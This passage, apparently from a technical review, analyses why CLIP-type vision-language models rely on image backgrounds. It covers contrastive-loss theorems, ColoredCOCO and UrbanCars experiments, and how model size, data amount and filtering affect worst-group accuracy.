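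COVAR gives a second test of model size. Among three CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B, accuracy on the images with new backgrounds rose from 59.7% for ViT-L/14 to 60.2% for ViT-H/14 and 61.6% for ViT-bigG/14. The background accounted for 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8% of their errors, or 6.8, 6.5 and 6.8 errors per 100 images, so by this measure the larger models made no fewer background errors. This result agrees with the nearly flat log-odds gaps on CounterAnimal, though the method's undercounting weakens it. A newer SigLIP 2 model made about 9.3 background errors per 100 images, more than any of the three, even though its accuracy was higher at 63.3%.

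## Why does training on web captions tie backgrounds to object names?

Training rewards CLIP for using anything in a picture that helps match it to its caption, whether or not the caption mentions it. If most polar bears in the data stand on snow and most other animals don't, snow helps CLIP match a picture to the caption "a polar bear". Researchers disagree about how often such a background outweighs the animal. Some have proved that training on captions leads to failure on unusual backgrounds, and others have proved that it protects against this failure. They reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how strong the background is and how detailed the captions are.

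### The contrastive loss

Training draws a batch of $N$ pictures with their captions. As before, $\phi(x_i)$ is the vector for picture $x_i$ and $\omega(t_j)$ the vector for caption $t_j$. The score of a picture and a caption is $s_{ij}=\phi(x_i)\cdot\omega(t_j)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a positive number that sets the scale. CLIP minimises

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

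The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for picture $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of choosing the right picture for caption $i$. The loss does not distinguish objects from backgrounds.

Suppose a picture shows a distant polar bear, and the bear alone gives scores of 2 for "polar bear", 2 for "brown bear", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car". The correct caption then has a probability of 39.9%, and its loss term is 0.92. If snow adds 1 to the "polar bear" score, the probability rises to 64.4% and the loss term falls to 0.44. If grass instead subtracts 1, the probability falls to 19.7% and the loss term rises to 1.63.

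In LAION-5B, Wang, Lin and colleagues found a mixture of 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. With that mixture, the average loss in the example is 0.51 when the network uses the background and 0.92 when it doesn't, so training would keep the association despite the exception.

Snow is less useful for matching images to captions when a batch contains several images of polar bears on snow. It can't distinguish "a polar bear swimming" from "a polar bear asleep", so the network has to use details of the animal, provided that the captions mention them.

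### When "waterbird" and "water" get the same vector

Setlur and colleagues analyse a simplified form of this training. Each image has a label $y$ (waterbird or landbird) and a background $c$ (water or land), both written as $+1$ or $-1$. The background matches the label with probability $p$. The image network receives

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}=c,$$

along with noise inputs that carry no information. The bird is therefore a noisy cue and the background a perfectly clear one. There are four equally common captions, which in the case of Waterbirds would be "waterbird", "landbird", "water" and "land". Each names the class or the background, never both. Both networks are linear, and the loss is a simpler relative of CLIP's called the spectral contrastive loss:

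$$L=-2\,\mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\big[\phi(x)\cdot\omega(t)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{random}}\big[(\phi(x)\cdot\omega(t))^2\big].$$

The first term rewards high scores for matching pairs. The second penalises large scores, positive or negative, for pictures and captions drawn independently.

If $p=0.95$, then 95% of the images that fit "waterbird" also fit "water", 5% fit "land" and none fit "landbird". The text network therefore loses little by treating "waterbird" and "water" as synonyms. Theorem 4.2, which covers an embedding space with two dimensions, gives them exactly the same vector:

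$$\omega(\text{waterbird})=\omega(\text{water})=(1,1),\qquad \omega(\text{landbird})=\omega(\text{land})=(1,-1).$$

The first coordinate is the same for every caption, so only the second can separate them. With more dimensions, "waterbird" could differ from "water", but only weakly. In the matrix that records how often two captions fit the same image, the direction that separates "waterbird" and "water" from "landbird" and "land" has a strength of $2p=1.9$, compared with $2(1-p)=0.1$ for the direction that would separate "waterbird" from "water".

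With identical vectors, the zero-shot bird and background classifiers give the same answer for every picture, so one must be wrong when a waterbird is on land. Theorem 4.1 shows that when the bird features are noisy enough, both classifiers rely on the background. The bird classifier is then less accurate than random guessing on the minority groups, while the background classifier is nearly perfect.

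Real CLIP models are less extreme. If the bird and background classifiers always agreed, their accuracies in each minority group would add up to 100%. Setlur and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 59.4% for birds and 90.6% for backgrounds. These add up to 150%, so CLIP's text network must distinguish the two kinds of description to a considerable extent.

### Why unlimited data does not repair this

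Both theorems already assume unlimited data. The reason that it doesn't help is easiest to see by minimising the spectral loss directly over linear networks, without the extra constraints that Theorem 4.2 places on them. The zero-shot score for "waterbird" over "landbird" is then proportional to

$$(1-q^2)\,x_{\text{core}}+q\,\sigma^2\,x_{\text{spu}},\qquad q=2p-1.$$

The formula does not depend on the number of images. In this version, "waterbird" and "water" have different vectors, but the bird classifier still relies on the background, because the background helps predict which caption fits a picture when the bird is indistinct. The table gives the formula's values for $p=0.95$.

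| Core noise $\sigma$ | Background weight relative to core weight | Accuracy on minority images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.01% |
| 1/2 | 1.18 | 35.6% |
| 1/3 | 0.53 | 92.2% |

Adding more pictures from the same source changes neither $p$ nor $\sigma$. A different source could help if it included more birds in unusual places. With $\sigma=1$, lowering $p$ from 0.95 to 0.75 raises minority accuracy from 0.01% to 63.1%.

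The model leaves out two ways in which larger pretraining might reduce reliance on the background. First, its image network is linear, so it can't make the bird clearer than it is in the input. A deep network can learn to recognise bills and feet, which would lower the noise in the representation. Second, the model assumes that the pretraining data has the same correlation as the task and no captions about anything else. On the web, water also appears with boats, swimmers and bridges, and training on their captions can help the text network separate "water" from "waterbird". The theorems therefore show why more of the same data doesn't necessarily help, but they don't rule out that larger models or more varied data could.

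### How strong does the background have to be?

Theorem 1 of Wang, Lin and colleagues lets the strength of the background vary. The core feature again follows $\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2)$, but the spurious feature follows $\mathcal N(b\,c,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2)$, where $b$ is its size relative to the core feature. They interpret a large $b$ as a background that takes up much of the image. Each caption describes the same two values as its picture. With linear networks $W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for text, and $s_{ij}$ now without the factor $\tau$, the loss is

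$$L=\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\big[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\|W_I^{\top}W_T\|_F^2.$$

This linearised contrastive loss is the average amount by which mismatched pairs outscore matching ones, plus a penalty on large weights.

The theorem requires an almost perfect correlation, a core feature that varies more than the spurious one, many images and networks with many parameters. If in addition

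$$b\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2+2}{2},$$

the error on images with the wrong background is at least about 50%, while accuracy on images with the usual background remains high. For $\sigma=1$, the background has to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the animal.

The condition reflects a simple competition. The solution scores a picture against a caption by how strongly their features vary together in the training data, so the zero-shot score for $y=+1$ is proportional to

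$$(1+\sigma^2)\,x_{\text{core}}+q\,b\,x_{\text{spu}}.$$

For minority images, the average of this score times the label is $1+\sigma^2-q\,b^2$, which is negative when $b$ is large. The published proof uses covariances that are exact only for $b=1$, but its conclusion still holds with the correct ones.

In the earlier example of supervised training, with a core feature of size 1, the minority margin after one step was proportional to $1-q\,b^2$. Caption training adds $\sigma^2$, the variance of the core feature. When a caption describes an unusual polar bear, the description helps the network match the caption to its own picture, so the network benefits from attending to how polar bears differ. Theorem 1 shows that a strong enough background can outweigh this benefit.

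### Fine-tuning on coloured backgrounds

To test the theory, Wang, Lin and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, which places nine classes of objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, on plain coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class have the background colour assigned to that class, and the other 20% have one of ten other colours. In the test for unfamiliar combinations, each object appears on the colours assigned to the other eight classes.

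Researchers fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models with CLIP's own training objective. One set of captions named only the object ("a photo of [object]"), and another also named the background colour. For comparison, they fine-tuned the image networks on ordinary class labels with empirical risk minimization (ERM).

| Training on ColoredCOCO | ResNet-50, usual colours | ResNet-50, changed colours | ViT-B/16, usual colours | ViT-B/16, changed colours |
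|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Captions name the object | 95.7% | 0.8% | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Captions name object and colour | 94.1% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Class labels, ERM | 94.4% | 5.3% | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Guessing among nine classes would score 11%, so an accuracy near zero means the model recognised the colour and predicted the class that usually went with it. The ViT-B/16 trained on captions that named only the object did better, but it still lost 77 points. Naming the colour in the captions did not help either model, even though a caption that mentions a blue background gives the network a word other than the object's name to connect with blue pixels.

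Before fine-tuning, changing the colours lowered the models' accuracy by less than two points. The failure therefore came from the biased images and captions, which CLIP's objective did not reliably protect against. Wang, Lin and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy on the usual colours, which favours models that use colour.

The 80% correlation is also more severe than it sounds. The ten other colours seem to be separate from the nine class colours. If so, each class colour appeared with only one class in training, so it identified that class with certainty. Waterbirds is milder in this respect because both classes appear on both backgrounds.

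A weak text network could have caused the failure, so Wang, Lin and colleagues ran another experiment without one, using coloured handwritten digits. They replaced each caption with an exact code for the digit and the colour, and trained the image network to predict both. Describing the background exactly made no clear difference to accuracy after they reversed the colours. In the version with two digits, strong colour correlation and 10% label noise, accuracy was 50.1% both with this training and with ordinary class labels. In the version with ten digits, accuracy on the two digits whose colours they reversed was 48.0% with this training and 52.1% with class labels.

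### Proofs that captions can protect against backgrounds

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) finds a benefit from captions in a very similar model. Wang, Lin and colleagues build on its analysis and use the same linearised loss and the same kind of networks. But in the 2023 model, the core and spurious features have the same average size, so $b=1$. With $\sigma=1$ and an almost perfect correlation, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues prove that caption training gives 69% accuracy on minority images. A supervised classifier with many parameters reaches at most 33%, by a theorem from Sagawa and colleagues' work on overparameterised models.

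Xue and colleagues then vary the amount of detail in the captions. If a share $\pi$ of captions describes how the individual animal looks and the rest give only its class, the weight on the core feature becomes $1+\pi\sigma^2$, so the protection shrinks as $\pi$ falls. The table shows accuracy on minority images for different values of $\pi$ and background strength, with $\sigma=1$, $p=0.95$ and a spurious feature without noise.

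| Captions that describe the animal | $b=1$ | $b=1.5$ | $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.9% | 49.5% | 21.2% |
| Half | 65.5% | 36.3% | 8.1% |
| None | 54.0% | 15.3% | 0.5% |

The results of Xue and colleagues and of Wang, Lin and colleagues are therefore compatible. The first column of the table covers backgrounds no stronger than the object, as in the proof by Xue and colleagues, and the other two cover the stronger backgrounds in Theorem 1. ColoredCOCO makes failure more likely because a plain colour is probably a strong cue and none of the captions describes how an object looks. It does not test whether detailed captions would have helped.

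In the same model, describing variation in the background has almost no effect, because the protection comes from detail about the core feature. Xue and colleagues confirmed both predictions on images of handwritten digits, where low digits appeared mostly on shades of blue and high digits mostly on shades of red. Robustness fell when the simulated captions stopped specifying the digit, but hardly changed when they stopped specifying the shade.

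### Learning about one object from pictures of another

Xue and colleagues also describe a benefit of varied data. If every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a supervised network may treat green as part of what makes a tree. Pictures of wolves or ski resorts may show bare trees in the background. A supervised network trained only on the labels "wolf" and "ski resort" is unlikely to learn about these trees, but training on captions that mention them helps a model separate trees from the colour green.

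Their model for this has $m$ pairs of classes. Each pair has its own core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size $\alpha$ that always matches the class in training. The same features also appear in the images of other pairs, weakened by a factor $\beta$, and there they vary independently. If the captions mention everything, zero-shot accuracy is 100% even after the correlations disappear, provided that

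$$\beta^2 m>\frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta}-1+\beta^2.$$

With $\beta=1/3$ and a spurious feature twice as strong as the core feature, this requires at least 65 pairs, or 130 classes. If the spurious feature is ten times as strong, it requires 1,793 pairs, or 3,586 classes. Supervised training on the same data with the stronger spurious feature gives at most 60% accuracy.

Captions also have to mention these incidental objects often enough. With 200 pairs, $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1/3$, each incidental feature must appear in at least about 32% of the captions where it could. Below that threshold, accuracy is at most 50%. More data could therefore reduce reliance on backgrounds if it adds new kinds of scene and captions that describe them, but more photos of polar bears on snow, captioned "polar bear", would not have this effect.

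The proof assumes an idealised case where all the correlations within other classes vanish. On the web they may persist. For example, a tree that appears incidentally in an image may still be green most of the time.

The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using COCO and Conceptual Captions, a set of captioned web images, and tested the networks on six altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet. Networks trained on captions had higher effective robustness than networks trained on labels, and reducing the captions to labels removed some of the advantage. But the caption-trained networks were less accurate than the label-trained ones on ordinary images and about equally accurate on the shifted ones. In a separate experiment with networks trained from scratch, robustness fell when the loss no longer compared pictures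 with captions from the same class, as the theory predicts.

### Do the captions matter, or only the images?

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, found no such advantage when they held the images fixed. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 with CLIP's method on the photographs and texts, and another on the same photographs with class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both kinds of model were about equally accurate on shifted images. Neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models, even when the text network started from OpenAI's trained weights.

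In a second experiment, they used 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, a collection on which CLIP does gain effective robustness. They started with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the photographs without their captions. Searching the captions for ImageNet class names gave them labels for 1.7 million photographs, and they fine-tuned the network on these as an ordinary classifier.

| Training on the Flickr photographs | ImageNet | Average on shifted images |
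|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier had no text network but nearly matched CLIP's effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training images, and that captions help indirectly by allowing training on unlabelled photographs.

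Xue and colleagues dispute this and also credit the loss and the captions. The kind of caption may explain part of the disagreement. The Flickr text names the ImageNet class for 94% of the photographs, but it need not describe the object. For example, one picture of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The COCO captions were written specifically to describe the images. In Xue and colleagues' model, captions that only name the class give little protection, so both findings could be correct for their own data. Fang and colleagues' experiments probably tell us more about models trained on ordinary web text, because they used such text and compared models on identical images.

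Their tests provide less evidence about backgrounds. Most of the shifted images are sketches, artworks or newly collected photographs, and none of the tests splits a class by background. ObjectNet comes closest because it shows household objects on random backgrounds, but it also varies their rotation and the viewpoint. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

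The proofs also need to be read with care because their results depend on the choice of simplified loss. With a background of size 1, $\sigma=1$, $p=0.95$ and captions that name only the class or the background, the linearised loss gives 54.0% accuracy on minority images and the spectral loss gives 0.01%. A noisy core feature, here the object, often produces large scores for random pairs. The spectral loss penalises those scores and so gives the feature less weight, while the linearised loss has no such penalty. Setlur and colleagues describe the spectral loss as equivalent to more general contrastive losses, and Xue and colleagues argue that the linearised loss closely captures the behaviour of losses like CLIP's. The results differ so much that at least one of the two losses must be a poor guide to how strongly CLIP weights a noisy object.

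### How strong are the correlations on the web?

The theorem of Wang, Lin and colleagues assumes an almost perfect correlation, but their search of LAION-5B suggests that most real correlations are weaker. Their counts for the 44 animals total 1,067 images with the easy background and 346 with the hard one, so the easy background appears in 75.5% of these images.

The figure varies widely between animals. The count was 58 on earth and 2 on a human hand or body for whiptail lizards, and 78 on grass and 3 in front of trees for African hunting dogs. The counts for king snakes were almost equal, with 24 on earth and 21 on grass. Arctic foxes were slightly more common on grass, the hard background, than on snow.

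These counts are too small to estimate the correlation for a single animal. The search also ranks images by how well they match the name, so it may favour typical scenes over unusual ones. The contrastive loss also depends on more than the correlation within one animal's pictures. Grass is common behind many animals, so it does little to identify a caption, whereas snow is rarer and can identify "polar bear" even if the two occur together less reliably. The counts also exclude the captions, so they don't measure how often web text describes the animal in enough detail to provide the protection that Xue and colleagues predict.

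## Which matters more: parameters, amount of data or filtering?

Across public CLIP-type models, the amount of pretraining data predicts worst-group accuracy better than the number of parameters does. But much of the benefit of data comes from moving beyond very small datasets. The evidence that extra parameters do harm comes mainly from a few model families. Filtering clearly raises general accuracy, but its largest reported benefit for worst-group accuracy comes from a comparison that does not isolate the effect of filtering.

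### 194 models on three tests

Sarridis and colleagues tested almost every model in OpenCLIP, an open-source collection of CLIP-type models, zero-shot on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. They measured general accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on the other two, with one spurious feature in CelebA and two in UrbanCars.

They then compared the ranking of the models by each design choice with their ranking by accuracy. Spearman's rank correlation, when there are no ties, is

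$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

| Design choice | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
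| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Parameter count predicted ImageNet accuracy well but barely predicted performance on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of UrbanCars performance, with a correlation of 0.27. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet reached 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group.

These correlations show how consistent a relationship is, not how large the effect is. The 194 models were also trained on only 24 different datasets, so for the amount of data, the number of independent observations is closer to 24 than to 194. With 24 independent observations, a correlation of 0.41 would only just be statistically significant.

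Larger models often also have more training data and smaller patches. To isolate the effect of parameter count, Sarridis and colleagues selected 11 sets of vision transformers that differed in size but shared a model family, dataset, image resolution and patch size. Within these sets, larger networks scored on average 2.63 points higher on ImageNet, 0.56 points lower on the worst CelebA group and 4.22 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group. The CelebA difference is equivalent to misclassifying about one more of the 180 photographs of blond men in the test set. The UrbanCars difference is large enough to examine further.

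### Do larger networks in the same family do worse?

The table shows seven of the 11 sets, each ordered from the smallest network to the largest. CLIPA is a way of training CLIP with less compute, and MetaCLIP 2 is a family of CLIP models trained on curated web data.

| Family and data | Image width (pixels) | ImageNet | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | 75.2 → 77.9 → 77.5 → 80.1 | 72.8 → 48.8 → 70.0 → 78.4 |
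| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | 77.9 → 79.5 → 80.9 | 48.0 → 26.8 → 55.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | 79.6 → 81.5 → 82.7 | 52.8 → 79.2 → 58.4 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 256 | 79.3 → 82.3 → 84.5 | 82.4 → 34.4 → 50.4 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 384 | 80.7 → 83.2 → 85.0 | 78.4 → 38.4 → 73.6 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 224 | 73.1 → 79.9 | 46.1 → 52.0 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 378 | 82.3 → 83.0 | 76.8 → 31.2 |

The average of −4.22 points comes from 26 comparisons, covering every possible pair within the 11 sets, so one unusual network can count several times. For example, the LAION-2B network that scored 48.8% appears in three of that set's six pairs. The nine pairs from SigLIP and SigLIP 2 average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5.

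The decline remains when each set is counted once. But versions of a network at different resolutions usually share much of their training, so the 11 sets amount to about six independent training programmes. Averaged over resolutions, the largest network in each set gains 3 to 8 points over the smallest for LAION-2B, CommonCrawl-2.5B and CLIPA, but loses 18 to 21 points for SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2. Three programmes with gains and three with losses can't establish a general effect of size in either direction.

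Even within SigLIP, worst-group accuracy does not fall steadily as networks get larger. At 384 pixels, it drops from 67.2% for the base network to 56.8% for the large one, but the still larger SO400M scores 86.4%, among the best results in the study. SO400M uses slightly smaller patches, so it was not part of the matched sets.

The LAION-2B networks also differ in how long they trained. *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) reports that the first ViT-g made only about a third as many passes through the data as ViT-L and ViT-H. OpenCLIP offers that version and a later one that trained longer. The third score in the LAION-2B row is probably an average of the two, because the corresponding ImageNet accuracy is a point below the 78.5% that *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) reports for the longer-trained version.

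### Groups where the surroundings mislead

Sarridis and colleagues also grouped the UrbanCars images by whether the background and the second object matched the car, and correlated performance on each group with model size and the amount of data.

| UrbanCars images | Correlation with parameters | Correlation with amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Both match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background misleads | 0.49 | 0.61 |
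| Second object misleads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both mislead | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They conclude that larger models make better use of context, which helps when the context is right but becomes unreliable when it is wrong. However, the correlation with model size stays positive even when both cues are misleading, so these figures do not show larger models getting worse on such images. A misleading background alone hardly weakens the correlation, and most of the decline appears when the second object is misleading.

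In both columns, every part of the dataset has a higher correlation than overall worst-group accuracy, which has a correlation of 0.05 with parameters and 0.41 with data. This is puzzling if the worst group is simply the one with the most misleading surroundings. One explanation is that worst-group accuracy also depends on something else that varies between models, such as a general preference for one type of car.

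### Could a shifted threshold cause the jumps?

A zero-shot model chooses between descriptions of urban cars (such as "sedan") and country cars (such as "pickup"). If one set of descriptions happens to be closer to photographs in general in embedding space, the model favours that answer for every car, whatever the background, which has the same effect as moving the decision threshold.

A small invented example shows how much this could matter. Let $d$ be an image's score for the urban descriptions minus its score for the country descriptions, so that the model answers "urban" when $d>0$. For images with misleading surroundings, suppose that

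$$d\sim\mathcal N(1-\delta,\,1)\ \text{for urban cars},\qquad d\sim\mathcal N(-1-\delta,\,1)\ \text{for country cars}.$$

The constant $\delta$ is the preference for the country descriptions. The accuracies are then $\Phi(1-\delta)$ and $\Phi(1+\delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Preference $\delta$ | Urban cars | Country cars | Average | Worst group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
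| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 81.2% | 69.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 50.0% | 0.92 |

In every row, the model separates the two types of car equally well, as the constant AUC shows, and the surroundings have the same influence. Yet worst-group accuracy falls by 34 points, while average accuracy over both types falls by only 10.

No published result measures $\delta$ for these models, so a shifted threshold is an inference. One reason to make it is that the jumps are too large to be chance. Scores for single models are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests 125 test images in each group, twice as many as a 500-image test set would provide. The standard error of a group's accuracy is then at most about 4.5 points, but SigLIP 2 drops by 48 points from the base network to the large one.

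The scores also jump when only the resolution changes. For the largest SigLIP 2 network, going from 256 to 384 pixels changes ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and accuracy on the worst CelebA group by 0.1, but raises accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group by 23.2 points. For the larger MetaCLIP 2 network, a similar change lowers accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group by 20.8 points. A sharper image seems unlikely to make one model rely much less on the surroundings and another much more. A small shift between two sets of descriptions could easily raise or lower the score.

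Prompt wording also affects the results. Sarridis and colleagues put each type of car into the phrase "a photo of a … car", which gives awkward descriptions such as "a photo of a truck car". When they repeated the test with the 80 prompt templates commonly used for ImageNet, the correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. With 194 models, that is statistically significant by their criterion, so the claim that size becomes irrelevant depends on the original prompts. Data size still had the stronger correlation, which rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

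Threshold shifts probably can't explain the whole pattern. They would add noise to the results for misleading images, which would weaken the correlation with data size as well as with parameters. But the correlation with data size is just as high when both cues mislead as when both match. So extra parameters seem to help less on images with a misleading object, even if the 4.2-point loss isn't a reliable estimate of their effect.

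### Larger models on a test without a threshold

A constant preference for one class doesn't affect the AUC, because the AUC only compares the scores of different images for the same description. *From What to How* used it to test whether four CLIP vision transformers (B/32, B/16, L/14 and H/14) give images a high score for a class they don't show.

To find such images, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image's features as the sum of a few components out of many possible ones:

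$$x=\sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x).$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of component $i$, $a_i$ is how active it is in the image, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part left unexplained. At most 64 of 30,000 components could be active at once. Components are often easier to interpret than single neurons. For example, a component may respond mainly to red backgrounds or to written words.

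They then estimated how much each component contributed to the similarity $y$ between an image and a class description:

$$R_i\approx a_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}.$$

A component's contribution is roughly how much the similarity would fall if the component were switched off. For each ImageNet class, the researchers recorded the usual contributions on real images of the class. They then took images of other things that CLIP confidently assigned to the class, and flagged any component that contributed more than three standard deviations above its usual level. They inspected the flagged images by hand and found more than 220 failures. Some came from spurious visual features, and others from language, including compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat".

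The final test combined these distractors with 50 spurious features from Neuhaus and colleagues' ImageNet study. Larger CLIP models consistently ranked true images of a class further above the distractors. They also ranked the true images further above images of unrelated ImageNet classes, so part of the improvement probably reflects better recognition in general. ViT-H/14 represented over 20% more distinct concepts than ViT-B/16, which could help it distinguish a class from things that often appear with that class.

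This result fits the idea that thresholds, rather than worse features, cause many of the erratic UrbanCars scores. But the support is indirect and comes from only four networks. The distractors show a cue without the object, whereas every UrbanCars image contains a car, and its surroundings may suggest a different answer. A model could learn that an empty bird feeder is not a hummingbird and still misclassify a pickup on a city street.

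An experiment on skin lesions in the same study shows why a threshold shift and a spurious feature can be hard to tell apart. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of a medical CLIP model to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. Adding red colour to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The colour pushed every image towards "not melanoma", much as $\delta$ pushes every car towards "country" in the example above, but here the push came from the image. The researchers could detect it because they compared the same lesions with and without the colour. After they retrained the classifier with random variation added along the direction for red, adding the colour lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

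### How much of the data effect comes from small datasets?

In the study by Sarridis and colleagues, the models trained on the smallest datasets are very weak. Those trained on CommonPool-13M (13 million images) average 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst UrbanCars group. They have barely learned to recognise objects, so their low worst-group accuracy is weak evidence of how much they rely on backgrounds.

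Much of the correlation comes from these weak models. The study gives average UrbanCars scores for 19 datasets. Their rank correlation with dataset size is about 0.63, but it drops to about 0.38 without the three datasets of 128 million images or fewer. Among the larger datasets, more images don't reliably mean a higher score. LAION-Aesthetics, with 900 million images, averages 66.7%, while WebLI, with 10 billion, averages 63.2%.

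Comparisons that use the same network are more informative. The study's patch-size results include base-size vision transformers (ViT-B) trained on a smaller and a larger dataset of the same kind.

| Network | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset | Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | 66.4% → 67.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | 52.0% → 66.0% |
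| ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP-400M | CommonCrawl-2.5B | 71.2% → 70.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | MetaCLIP-400M | CommonCrawl-2.5B | 54.4% → 69.2% |

The last two rows assume that the CommonCrawl-2.5B models come from MetaCLIP. The only models in OpenCLIP's earlier list that were trained on 2.5 billion CommonCrawl images are MetaCLIP's, and Hugging Face, which hosts one of them, also lists CommonCrawl as the source of that model's training data.

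More data added about 14 points for ViT-B/32 and almost nothing for ViT-B/16. ViT-B/32 divides the image into a quarter as many patches, so it might need more data to make up for its coarser view. Alternatively, the threshold may happen to suit the versions trained on 400 million images poorly. Sarridis and colleagues found that wider patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average, but in this table the two networks differ greatly only with the smaller datasets.

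Models trained on larger datasets are often also trained for longer, so the effect of longer training can be mistaken for an effect of more data. Gadre and colleagues list ViT-L/14 models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B for about 13 billion samples each, counting repeated images. LAION-2B has over five times as many distinct images, but ImageNet accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.1%. The LAION-2B model that Sarridis and colleagues tested was trained on 32 billion samples, according to OpenCLIP, and reached 75.2%. For ImageNet accuracy, longer training on LAION-2B therefore seems to have mattered more than the additional images. It is unknown whether the same holds for worst-group accuracy, but a correlation with dataset size can't separate the effect of more images from that of longer training.

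### Did filtering add 25 points?

Among models trained on datasets of about two billion images, those trained on DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues describe CommonCrawl-2.5B as unfiltered and attribute the gap to "curation alone".

The models in this comparison also differ in design and training, so it does not support that conclusion. DFNDR-2B was made for MobileCLIP2, a family of small, fast networks. It adds reinforcement to a filtered dataset, which means that a network also learns from the outputs of other trained models. DFN-2B has the same kind of filtering without reinforcement, and its models average 62.8%, close to the 62.2% for LAION-2B and 15.9 points below DFNDR-2B. The network design or the reinforcement therefore probably explains much of the 25-point difference.

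CommonCrawl-2.5B is also probably filtered. If its models are from MetaCLIP, they were trained on curated data. *Demystifying CLIP Data*, which introduced MetaCLIP, describes selecting from a raw pool of web images a subset that is balanced across a long list of concepts. The 25-point gap would then be between two curated datasets.

The labels cause a similar problem for CommonPool and DataComp. CommonPool is a pool of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, and DataComp-1B is a subset of about 1.4 billion that Gadre and colleagues selected from it. The UrbanCars averages are close, at 62.0% for DataComp-1B and 60.8% for CommonPool-12.8B, but they probably don't isolate the effect of filtering, because the CommonPool row probably includes filtered models. Its ImageNet accuracy has an average of 74.7% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Both figures match those of three models that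 Gadre and colleagues trained, which have accuracies of 72.3%, 75.5% and 76.4%. Only the first of these used the whole pool, but OpenCLIP lists all three under the CommonPool name. The average and standard deviation in the CommonPool-1B row likewise match those of a set of one unfiltered and five filtered models.

Neither comparison therefore gives a usable estimate of how filtering affects worst-group accuracy. The study also includes seven matched groups in which the dataset varies while the model family, resolution and patch size stay fixed. Curated and larger datasets tended to do better in these groups, but the study does not list the number of parameters as fixed.

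Gadre and colleagues ran a much cleaner experiment, although they did not use images chosen to test spurious features. They trained the same network, ViT-L/14, on different subsets of CommonPool and fixed the number of training samples at 12.8 billion, so the network saw each image more often when the subset was smaller. One filter kept the 30% of images that best matched their captions according to an existing CLIP model. Another kept images that resembled ImageNet's training photographs.

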